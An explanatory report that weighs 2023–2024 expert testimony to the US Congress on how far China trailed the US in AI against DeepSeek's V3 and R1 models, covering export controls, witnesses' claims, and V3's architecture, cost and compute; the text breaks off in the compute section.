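# Testimony to the US Congress on China's AI lag, 2023–2024, checked against DeepSeek and later Chinese models

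## What can it mean to say that China is years behind in AI?

In 2023 and 2024, several expert witnesses told the US Congress that Chinese AI companies trailed American ones by years, or that US limits on chip sales would keep them behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released two language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, that came much closer to the best American models than most of that testimony had suggested. Whether the witnesses were wrong depends on what each meant by "behind" and whether they were describing the present or predicting the future.

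### Models and compute

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text or computer code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was a frontier model in the spring of 2023, but a model with the same abilities would not have been one two years later. A lab that is behind its rivals therefore stays just as far behind if it only improves as fast as they do.

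An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek published the weights of both V3 and R1, while most leading American companies keep theirs private and sell access over the internet. Outsiders can run any test they like on an open-weight model, whereas the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Labs may hold stronger models that they have not released, so public comparisons between the two countries cover only released models.

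Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours, so 2,000 chips running for 1,000 hours make two million chip-hours. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. Gregory Allen, who directed an AI center at the Washington think tank CSIS, wrote in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) that two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, held 95 percent of China's GPU market as of September 2022. He added that researchers build their models on Nvidia's software, so a customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve many hard programming problems again. This dependence made chip sales a tool of US policy.

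A reasoning model, such as R1, is trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. It uses extra compute on every question, so a shortage of chips can limit how many people a lab can serve as well as how large a model it can train. Most of the testimony from 2023 and 2024 predates the first widely known reasoning model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

### How expert claims reach Congress

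Witnesses before most Senate committees file a written statement at least a day ahead, summarize it briefly at the hearing and then take questions, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Senators often send more questions afterwards, which witnesses can answer in writing. Committees must make public a transcript or recording of any open hearing, and they usually publish the written statements with it. They seldom limit the length of these statements, so witnesses can include data and footnotes that wouldn't fit in a spoken answer. House procedure is similar. The House also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and contracts, their own or those of the organization they represent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

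Most committees rarely require an oath at legislative hearings. Sworn testimony is more common in investigations and, in the Senate, at confirmation hearings. Perjury requires an oath, but the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) notes that section 1001 of the federal criminal code also covers unsworn statements in congressional investigations and reviews. A violation can bring up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would have to show that the statement was false on a point that mattered, that the witness knew this or deliberately avoided knowing it, and that the witness meant to deceive. An honest misjudgment of Chinese labs is not an offense under that test, and a sincere prediction that fails seems very unlikely to be one, so the law gives lawmakers almost no protection against bad forecasts, though it gives them some against lies about the present.

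Much expert testimony about Chinese technology goes to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who can hold hearings, take testimony and administer oaths, and who send Congress a yearly report with recommendations. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) is a fair example of a USCC hearing. Two commissioners chaired it, nine experts appeared in three panels, and the commission posted their written statements and a transcript online. Witnesses advise the commission rather than Congress directly, so members of Congress may see a witness's claim only if the commissioners repeat it in the annual report.

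The same experts also give speeches, write articles and talk to reporters. These statements can show what a person believed at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what lawmakers heard, because lawmakers may not have been listening. No committee member could press the speaker on a vague phrase, a reporter may have cut a long answer down to its sharpest line, and section 1001 would not normally cover a remark at a conference. Such statements can still reach lawmakers through testimony. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), quoted at length from a magazine article he had written with two colleagues, so those passages became part of what senators were told.

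### Time, scores, compute, research and adoption

"Years behind" can refer to the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match it. Measuring this lag requires someone to decide what counts as a match. Until a match appears, only the minimum lag is known. For example, if no Chinese model has matched an American model released ten months ago, the lag for that model is at least ten months.

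A score gap is the difference between test results on one date. If the best American model gets 80 percent on a test and the best Chinese model gets 70, those ten points may represent three months of progress or two years, depending on how fast scores on that test have been rising. Researchers have built several indices and formulas to address this problem, but these disagree.

A country can also be behind in compute. In research on Chinese language models that Ding cited to the Senate, he and a co-author found that 17 models used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese-made ones. One of those three, PanGu-α, which Huawei released in 2021, appeared to have used far less compute than is considered good practice. But compute is an input, and a lab with fewer chips can make up some of the difference with better methods. Counting chips does not measure how much.

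China can also be behind in original research, meaning the discoveries that others follow. Analysts often measure this by counting papers, and the result depends on which papers they count. Ding warned senators that reports of China overtaking the United States in elite AI research tended to rely on journal articles. He argued that conference papers may be a better guide in such a fast-moving field, and Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2021 showed the United States consistently ahead on that measure over the previous decade. A country that is weak in original research can still be only a short time behind, because a lab can copy a published method much faster than its inventors found it.

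Finally, a country may lag in adoption, the extent to which its businesses, government and army use AI. The quality of its models may hardly matter to this kind of lag. Ding considered cloud computing (computing power and software rented over the internet) essential for putting AI applications to use, and noted that American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate.

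Ding based his testimony on the difference between research and adoption. He defined innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread innovations through its economy after they are made, whether at home or abroad. To compare the two, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a country ranking from the World Intellectual Property Organization, into two groups. For instance, he put the research spending of a country's top three firms under innovation, and the strength of links between businesses and universities under diffusion. He then averaged each country's world ranks on the indicators in each group.

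| Average world rank (lower is better) | China | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 places |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 places |

The two countries are almost level on innovation, but China is about 20 places further down on diffusion. An analyst who looked only at the innovation row would miss this gap. Ding thinks that observers of the Soviet Union made this kind of mistake after the Second World War, when they took strong research as a sign of general technological strength. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) had already given the USCC the same averages in February, seven months before the Senate hearing. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) made the wider argument in an academic journal.

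These numbers support the distinction well, but they are weak evidence for any particular claim about AI because they cover science and technology as a whole and date from before ChatGPT. Averaging ranks also discards the distances between countries, so the country in 20th place could be just behind the one in 19th or far behind it. The result depends on which indicators Ding put in which group. He told senators that his argument concerned long-run economic growth and that innovation might be the right thing to watch where military power is at stake. The same testimony put China nearly level in innovation overall but years behind in language models, the technology that most of the later argument was about.

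Allen also looked at adoption but had the opposite worry. He told the USCC that the United States was unquestionably the leader in the basic science of AI but that China might quickly take the lead in government and military use of it. His example was also Soviet. A physicist in Moscow published some of the key ideas behind stealth aircraft in 1962, but the Soviet Union never fielded one, while the United States did in 1981. Allen feared that the United States could similarly lead in the science of AI but fail to put it to use. He and Ding do not strictly contradict each other, because Ding was mostly writing about ordinary businesses and Allen about armies and security agencies. Still, a commissioner who read both statements that spring could have concluded that China was far behind in adopting technology or about to pull ahead, depending on which adopters the commissioner had in mind.

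### Nowcasts and forecasts

A claim about a gap also applies to a particular time. It can be a nowcast, which is an estimate of the gap at the time of speaking, or a forecast of what the gap will be later. Witnesses often don't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a witness tells a committee in March 2024: "The best Chinese model today is about as good as the best American model of March 2022, and chip controls will keep China at least two years behind through 2026." If a Chinese lab then releases a model in February 2025 that equals an American model from August 2024, the lag is six months and the forecast has failed. The claim about March 2024 may still have been right, and checking it requires comparing the models that existed at that time.

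The later release has some bearing on the nowcast. Labs take months to prepare a model, so a strong one released a few weeks after the hearing would suggest that the lab was already further along than its public products showed. One released a year later is much weaker evidence, because a lab can close a real gap in that time.

### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Many of the forecasts rested on export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them, issued the first broad set on October 7, 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says the controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. Allen read the package as one connected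 plan to cut China off from the best AI chips and from the design software, factory equipment and equipment parts that Chinese firms could use to make their own. Under this plan, Washington would also work to stop allied countries from supplying what US firms no longer could.

The rules covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. Whether a chip needed a license depended partly on its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that cut this speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Fast links matter in training, where thousands of chips have to share their results constantly, but the H800 was still a powerful chip, and DeepSeek used it. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor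 Export Controls Update* cites the bureau's assessment that chips still allowed under the 2022 rules could train AI models in ways very similar to the cutting edge.

On October 17, 2023 the bureau tightened the rules, with the main chip provisions set to take effect on November 16. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) lists the changes. The bureau dropped the interconnect test, so slowing the links between chips no longer avoided the license requirement. A chip now needed a license if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which the bureau added to prevent future workarounds. The bureau also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China or with a parent there, wherever they were buying, because Chinese firms could otherwise have obtained chips through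 foreign subsidiaries. The A800 and H800 could no longer be sold to China without a license, and in November Nvidia announced more chips for China, including the H20.

Both of Ding's appearances and Allen's fell between the two sets of rules, when Chinese companies could still legally buy slightly weakened Nvidia chips. They could also rent the full-strength chips from American cloud providers, as Ding told the Senate a month before the rules were updated. Witnesses in 2024 testified after the rules had been tightened, but Chinese labs still had the H800s they had already bought.

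## What did witnesses tell Congress in 2023 and 2024?

Lawmakers repeatedly asked about China in their early hearings on AI, and they got conflicting answers. Between March 2023 and November 2024 they heard that the United States was "not that far ahead", that Chinese labs were building poor copies of American systems, that China was years behind in language models, and that Chinese companies would replace Western leaders in most advanced industries within a decade. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it arose because the speakers had different kinds of gap in mind. None of the witnesses below gave Congress a numerical estimate of the lag, though Ding came closest with "years, not months". A cabinet secretary and a former chief executive of Google did give figures, but outside Congress.

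### Spring and summer 2023

That former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was also the first of these witnesses. On March 8, 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, he testified under oath at that Congress's first House hearing on AI. He chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he had founded to work on AI and other emerging technologies. Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chair, asked him how hardware such as chips fitted into American innovation. Schmidt replied that "this is a race, it's a competition, and we're not that far ahead", according to the official record, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023). He then thanked Congress for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States.

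Schmidt probably meant that the United States was ahead in AI or in technology generally. The question was about chips, but he had just told Mace that America had given its leadership in chipmaking to Taiwan.

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked more directly how well China was doing. Schmidt said that four or five American or British companies had extremely large language models, as did at least one Chinese company, Baidu. He added that the largest model outside the corporate world belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He concluded that the Chinese understood the technology "extremely well" and called the situation "a national emergency".

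This evidence shows that Chinese institutions could build big models. It doesn't show how good the models were, because a lab can use a great deal of compute on a mediocre one. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Schmidt how Silicon Valley was doing compared with China and Europe, but Schmidt's reply dealt only with Europe, so the subcommittee never got an estimate of the gap between the US and China. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, told Schmidt that the talk of an emergency had caught his attention and would keep it. Schmidt wanted Congress to pay for basic research, give universities access to more computing power, let in skilled foreigners and set up a civilian academy to train technologists for government.

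On June 22, the chairman of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas, opened a hearing by saying that the most sophisticated AI research still happened in the United States but that "this gap is narrowing". Lucas was not a witness, so his statement is evidence of what lawmakers already believed. He relied on a Stanford University study that ranked universities by the number of AI papers they published. According to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that nine of the top ten were Chinese and that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. Chinese papers also received nearly the same share of citations as American ones.

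A ranking of universities leaves out companies such as OpenAI and Google, which had built the models that prompted the hearing. It also counts papers, and Ding warned senators about that measure three months later. Lucas had some evidence that the gap in academic research was closing, but almost none about language models. He used this evidence to argue for strategic investment, a better-trained workforce and safeguards without overregulation.

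Dewey Murdick, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified the same day. He agreed that the gap was small but drew a different lesson, that fear of China should not deter Congress from overseeing the AI industry. Speaking of Chinese AI as a whole, he called China a "peer innovator" that was "never far ahead and never far behind either". He said that deploying language models did not seem to be a priority for China's leaders, who worried that a chatbot might bring up Tiananmen Square. Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, told the same committee that the United States was the global leader but that a major AI accident could erase its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

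On July 18, Alexandr Wang gave a House Armed Services subcommittee two different assessments of the US position in large language models. Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers and the Pentagon. William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether privacy protections put the United States at a disadvantage. Wang replied that in large language models "we have clearly raced ahead", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, later asked whether the Pentagon was years ahead of Russia and China, on par or years behind in putting the latest AI to use. Wang called language models "a jump ball", because both sides were still trying to put them to work. The first answer was about who had invented and built the best models and the second was about military adoption, so either one quoted alone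 gives only part of his view.

Wang also gave LaLota a reason not to rely on an early lead. American researchers had invented the techniques of computer vision, which lets software recognize faces and objects, but Beijing then paid for an industry to build face recognition for surveillance. By 2023, Wang said, Chinese companies and universities dominated the international leaderboards. This is a good argument that a lead in invention can disappear within a few years. It applied less clearly to language models, because Wang expected Beijing to be more reluctant to invest in a technology it could not easily censor.

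Wang also said that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government that year, and that its military devoted 1 to 2 percent of its budget to AI while the Pentagon devoted 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The two claims are consistent if the Pentagon's budget is roughly three times as large as the Chinese military's. When Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, pointed to private investment, Wang agreed that American companies were putting in "an incredible sum" but said that the military disparity remained. He added that China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020, though this number, like Schmidt's count, is weak evidence of their quality. Wang asked Congress for more AI spending, a central store of military data and more testing of AI systems. His company, Scale, sold data preparation services to the Pentagon and was building an evaluation platform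 for leading models. These business interests are a reason to check his figures, but they don't make the figures wrong.

Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same subcommittee that a year earlier he would have given the United States the advantage in algorithms and China the advantage in data, with hardware undecided. He now thought that language models might be shifting the advantage toward the United States, which dominated the underlying science and was restricting China's access to advanced chips. His view was partly a forecast that the United States could surge ahead if it was "aggressive and deliberate". He also wanted to limit Chinese cloud services.

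At the same hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how AI might spread to other countries, which bears on how long any lead could last. Wang pointed out that the United Arab Emirates had built a language model called Falcon 40B and put it online for anyone to download. He expected the technology to reach nearly everyone in some form. Kitchen called this "instant proliferation". Neither applied the point to China's lag, but open-weight models meant Chinese labs did not have to start from nothing.

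A week later, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave senators a much lower opinion of Chinese labs. He was testifying under oath to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI development and whether Washington needed to bring any of them into an international body. Russell named the United Kingdom as the closest competitor, according to the lightly edited record in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). He said that Chinese labs had "mostly been building copycat systems" that were not nearly as good as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In his view, Americans had "slightly overstated the level of threat that they currently present".

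Russell had visited China a month before he testified and talked to the major institutions working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. He had also sat on a panel at an event for China's top 50 AI startups, and he estimated that state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. He considered Chinese companies extremely good at recognizing voices, faces and even people's gait, but not close in areas such as reasoning and planning. He said China was ruining a pretty good academic sector by forcing researchers to meet numerical publication targets. Such targets can raise the number of papers without improving the research, which undercuts the figures Lucas had used a month earlier.

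Russell's expert impressions from a recent visit deserve some weight, but he named no Chinese model and cited no test results, so senators could not check how large the difference was. The word "copycat" doesn't establish the length of the lag, since a copy can appear weeks or years after the original. His conclusion was milder than the phrase people remember, and he limited it to the summer of 2023 with the word "currently". He also said that China definitely intended to lead, and that it was probably investing more public money than the United States, though less private money.

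Blumenthal had asked about cooperation, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher on the same panel, answered that countries needed to agree with China on safety measures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not estimate China's position. He argued that a secure supply chain for chips and models would let the United States impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

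### "Years, not months"

Ding made the strongest claim about the length of China's lag on September 19, 2023, when he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that in language models China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors". He was quoting *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article that he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao had published in *Foreign Affairs* earlier that year. Toner worked at CSET, and Xiao had recently studied Chinese language models with Ding.

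The testimony gave several causes for the gap. Chinese labs waited for Western labs to open new lines of research, political limits on speech held them back, and they had too little high-quality Chinese text. Chinese chipmakers were several generations behind, so many labs depended on American designs. Ding and Xiao had published the research behind the chip argument in April 2023 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

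In answer to questions, Ding also compared the performance of American and Chinese models. The South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* quotes him as saying that models like ChatGPT "still perform better than Chinese counterparts" on leaderboards that use prompts in Chinese. This was the best evidence of a gap between models that any 2023 witness offered, because Chinese labs had every reason to do well in their own language, so trailing on Chinese prompts suggested a real weakness.

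It was still evidence of a score gap rather than a lag. The causes Ding listed explain why Chinese labs might be behind, but not by how much. To show that the lag was already years long, he needed to show that the best Chinese models of September 2023 had only just matched American models from 2021 or earlier. His testimony includes no such comparison. A comparison with GPT-4 couldn't show it either, because GPT-4 was only six months old. "Years" was therefore partly a judgment about how long Chinese labs would need to catch up, although the sentence reads as a description of the present.

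Ding also forecast that the American lead in AI capabilities "should endure", mainly because China was weak at spreading new technology through its economy. For example, he counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, a low bar for teaching the subject well. China had 29 in 2020–2021 and the United States had 159. Such figures are some guide to how many competent engineers a country can train over a decade or more, but a much weaker guide to whether one well-funded company can hire the few hundred people it needs to build a frontier model. The forecast also had no end date, so a single Chinese release could strictly refute it only by taking the lead.

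He wanted senators to "keep calm" and avoid overhyping Chinese AI. Claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water", he wrote, and should not get in the way of sensible rules. He also asked Congress to help small businesses adopt AI and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers on technology until 1995.

Ding's argument about censorship came up repeatedly at hearings in 2023. Wang expected Beijing to squash much of the technology because it was impossible to censor. Kitchen said only that he hoped censorship would spoil the data Chinese labs collected. Murdick thought Chinese leaders were holding language models back, and Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University who testified beside Ding, said that forcing data to adhere to socialist thought kept Chinese developers at a disadvantage. All of them inferred what Chinese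 labs would be able to do from what the Chinese government feared, and none of them estimated at the hearings how much censorship would reduce capability. A lab can also train a strong model and then block the answers officials dislike, so censorship was a good reason to expect slower public launches in China but a poor reason to expect weak models.

On the same day, Allen, Murdick and Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, testified under oath to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee about the threats that AI and other new technologies posed to national security. In the oral record printed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the three spent most of their time on bioweapons, drones and faked video, and none of them estimated how far behind China was. Allen warned that export controls were not foolproof. He also said, about faked political videos, that China's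 being bad at something today does not mean that it will be bad at it two years from now. The same point applies to language models, and few other witnesses distinguished so clearly between an estimate of China's current abilities and a forecast.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House hearing that her department had no evidence that Huawei could make seven-nanometer chips at scale, according to the South China Morning Post. (Seven nanometers refers to a generation of chipmaking that was a few years old by then.) Her statement was about chip factories, and a Chinese lab with enough imported chips could be close behind in AI models even if those factories were far behind.

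### Numbers from outside the hearing room

In December 2023, Raimondo said at a defense forum, not in testimony, that the United States was a "couple of years ahead" of China. Her department ran the export controls, so she had better access to information than most speakers but also had a policy to defend. Her job covered both chips and AI, so it is hard to tell which the figure describes.

In February 2024, Wang told a symposium that China had "meaningfully caught up". Seven months earlier, in July 2023, he had told House members that the United States had clearly raced ahead in language models. He may have changed his mind as new Chinese models came out, or he may have meant a different kind of gap, just as his two answers in July were about different gaps.

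Schmidt's public estimates changed even more. He told the House in March 2023 that the United States was not that far ahead, then said in 2024 that it led China by "two to three years". The later estimate is the clearest claim about the lag from any speaker here and the easiest to test. However, he did not give it to Congress, and lawmakers who had relied on his testimony would have come away with nearly the opposite impression.

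### Autumn 2024

On September 17, 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Russell took testimony from former AI company insiders, including Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. She addressed China at the end of her statement because, she said, people often treated the fear of losing to China as a conclusive argument against any regulation. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, concluded that Chinese labs were "far from being poised to overtake the United States", citing the state of Chinese AI development, the regulations Beijing was already imposing, and the country's economic difficulties.

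The only source Toner cited for this was the 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article she had written with Ding and Xiao. Ding's statement traces back to the same article, so the two are best counted as one source, though a senator who recalled Ding's testimony might have taken Toner's as independent support. The article's figures on chips came from an April 2023 paper by Ding and Xiao, which was 17 months old when Toner testified. She had worked on Chinese AI for years and had lived in Beijing, so she surely knew more than the footnote shows, but her statement gave senators no newer evidence.

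These are different claims, however. "Years, not months" describes the length of the lag, but a country can be far from overtaking its rival while trailing it by only a few months. Toner's argument could hold even if the lag was short, as long as it was longer than any delay caused by regulation. She thought that targeted regulation need not slow American companies at all and might even help them. She wanted rules that included transparency requirements, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

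Toner also told the senators that there were no agreed-upon, scientifically grounded methods for comparing the capabilities of different AI models. She was talking about how hard it is to track progress toward AGI, but the point applies equally to comparisons between countries. Her own conclusion could still be right, since people can see a large difference without precise measurements, but any claim about a difference of months is much harder to defend.

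A week later, on September 24, Robert Atkinson gave a far gloomier forecast at a House Oversight hearing on Chinese political warfare. Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, had just finished a 20-month investigation of ten Chinese industries, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. In ITIF's *Testimony to the US House Oversight Committee* (2024), he said that Chinese companies had already pulled ahead in some areas and were on track to replace Western leaders in most of the others "in the next decade".

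Atkinson and Toner could both be right, although their conclusions seem to conflict. Atkinson was forecasting how whole industries would fare over ten years, and AI was only one of them. Toner was judging how close China was to overtaking the United States in AI in 2024. Atkinson's overall conclusion is a clear warning against assuming that a present lead will last, but it isn't evidence on the lag because we can't tell from it whether he thought Chinese language models were two months or two years behind.

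The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a similar argument in its yearly report to Congress in November 2024. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) opens by arguing that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where the first mover gains an advantage, and will enjoy the economic benefits far into the century. On this view, a Chinese lag is little reassurance, because losing even a short lead would do the US great harm. The commission recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

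The same month, Schmidt withdrew his estimate of two to three years. DeepSeek did not release V3 until December, so V3 cannot have changed his mind. His retraction suggests that close observers of the field could already see in the autumn of 2024 that the gap was smaller than they had thought. No one had yet corrected the record in Congress, where Ding's "years, not months" was still the most specific statement about language models by any of these witnesses.

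### How the claims served policy

Speakers' estimates of the gap did not determine which policies they favored. Ding thought the US lead was large and Murdick thought it was small, yet both told lawmakers not to let fear of China stop them from regulating AI. Kitchen and Raimondo also saw an American advantage and wanted to protect it by keeping technology from China. Schmidt and Wang used Chinese competition to argue for more spending, although Wang told the House that the United States was ahead in language models.

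The testimony may have been so vague about time partly because a more exact estimate of China's lag would have changed few of the recommendations. Witnesses could argue for more research money whether China was six months or three years behind. They could also argue for regulation even if the lag was fairly short, provided the rules wouldn't slow American labs much. Such an estimate would also have been hard to produce, and lawmakers seldom pressed for one. LaLota was unusual in asking a witness to choose between years ahead, on par and years behind, but his question was about the Pentagon's use of AI.

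The table sets out the main statements in date order. The quotation marks show the speakers' own words.

| Speaker | Date | Forum | Claim | Kind of gap | Nowcast or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | March 8, 2023 | House Oversight Committee | US "not that far ahead" | Unclear, probably AI in general | Nowcast |
| Frank Lucas (member of Congress) | June 22, 2023 | House Science Committee | "this gap is narrowing" | Research | Nowcast of a trend |
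| Dewey Murdick | June 22, 2023 | House Science Committee | China "never far ahead and never far behind" | AI in general | Nowcast |
| Alexandr Wang | July 18, 2023 | House Armed Services Committee | US has "clearly raced ahead" | Language models | Nowcast |
| Alexandr Wang | July 18, 2023 | House Armed Services Committee | Language models are "a jump ball" | Military adoption | Nowcast, with the outcome open |
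| Klon Kitchen | July 18, 2023 | House Armed Services Committee | Language models may be restoring the US advantage | Algorithms, data and chips | Both |
| Stuart Russell | July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | China "mostly" building "copycat systems" | Model quality and research | Nowcast |
| Ding | September 19, 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee | China "trails years, not months" | Lag in language models | Worded as a nowcast, partly a forecast |
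| Ding | September 19, 2023 | Senate Intelligence Committee | US lead "should endure" | AI capabilities | Forecast with no end date |
| Gina Raimondo | December 2023 | Outside testimony | US a "couple of years ahead" | Lag, in AI or chips | Nowcast |
| Alexandr Wang | February 2024 | Outside testimony | China has "meaningfully caught up" | Unclear | Nowcast |
| Eric Schmidt | 2024, withdrawn in November | Outside testimony | US ahead by "two to three years" | Lag | Nowcast |
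| Toner | September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | China "far from being poised to overtake" | Overall lead in AI | Mainly a forecast |
| Robert Atkinson, ITIF | September 24, 2024 | House Oversight Committee | Chinese firms on track to replace most Western leaders | Ten industries, including AI | Forecast for the next decade |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | Yearly report to Congress | A lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power | Stakes of the lead, not its size | Forecast |

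## What did DeepSeek release, and how close was it to the best American models?

DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou, released V3 on December 26, 2024, the month after the commission sent its report to Congress. It released R1 on January 20, 2025. V3 roughly matched the best American models other than reasoning models. R1 equaled o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, in mathematics and came close to it in programming contests, but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. DeepSeek published long accounts of how it trained both models, so outsiders could check much of what it claimed.

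### How V3 works

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, on each token (a word or piece of a word), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This design is called a mixture of experts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and in nearly all of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. One more expert handles every token. The amount of calculation depends on the 37 billion parameters in use, while what the model has learned can be spread over all 671 billion, but the chips running V3 still need enough memory to hold the whole model.

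If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck while others sit idle. Developers usually dealt with this by penalizing uneven choices during training, which pulls the model slightly away from predicting text. DeepSeek relied mainly on a lighter correction, raising the scores of underused experts and lowering those of overused ones when the router chose among them. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, which cut network traffic.

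V3 also saves memory in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier text. A model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and on long texts these take up a lot of memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for the standard design with the same dimensions. The compression helps mostly when people use the model, and especially with a reasoning model like R1, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens.

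DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and they need half the memory. But eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, so rounding errors could ruin a long training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale, so that an extreme value would reduce precision only in its own block. It also kept the steps most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

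A witness preparing for a hearing in September 2024 could already have read about most of V3's architecture, although not about how well it would work at this size. Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, the Mixtral model used one in January 2024, and DeepSeek published a paper on its own version that same month, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). DeepSeek's previous model, V2, released in May 2024, used both this design and the compressed attention memory.

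### What V3 cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Training it to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final training that turned it into a useful assistant took 5,000. Running continuously, DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 57 days to do all this.

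The figure covers one successful training run. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which could easily cost an ambitious lab more than the run itself. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed $25,000 each would cost about $51 million.

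The 5,000 hours of final training also look too small because they almost certainly don't include the work on an internal version of R1. DeepSeek used that version to generate some of the examples V3 learned from, a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Creating the released R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on top of V3's base model, far more than 5,000.

Despite these omissions, $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting enough chips to repeat the final run, for someone who already knew exactly what to do. It is a poor guide to what a company must spend to gain that knowledge, and comparing it with an American lab's total budget is a mistake.

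### How much compute V3 used

A common rule estimates training compute as six floating-point operations per active parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that each parameter needs when the model makes a prediction, and the other four come from working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For V3, this gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

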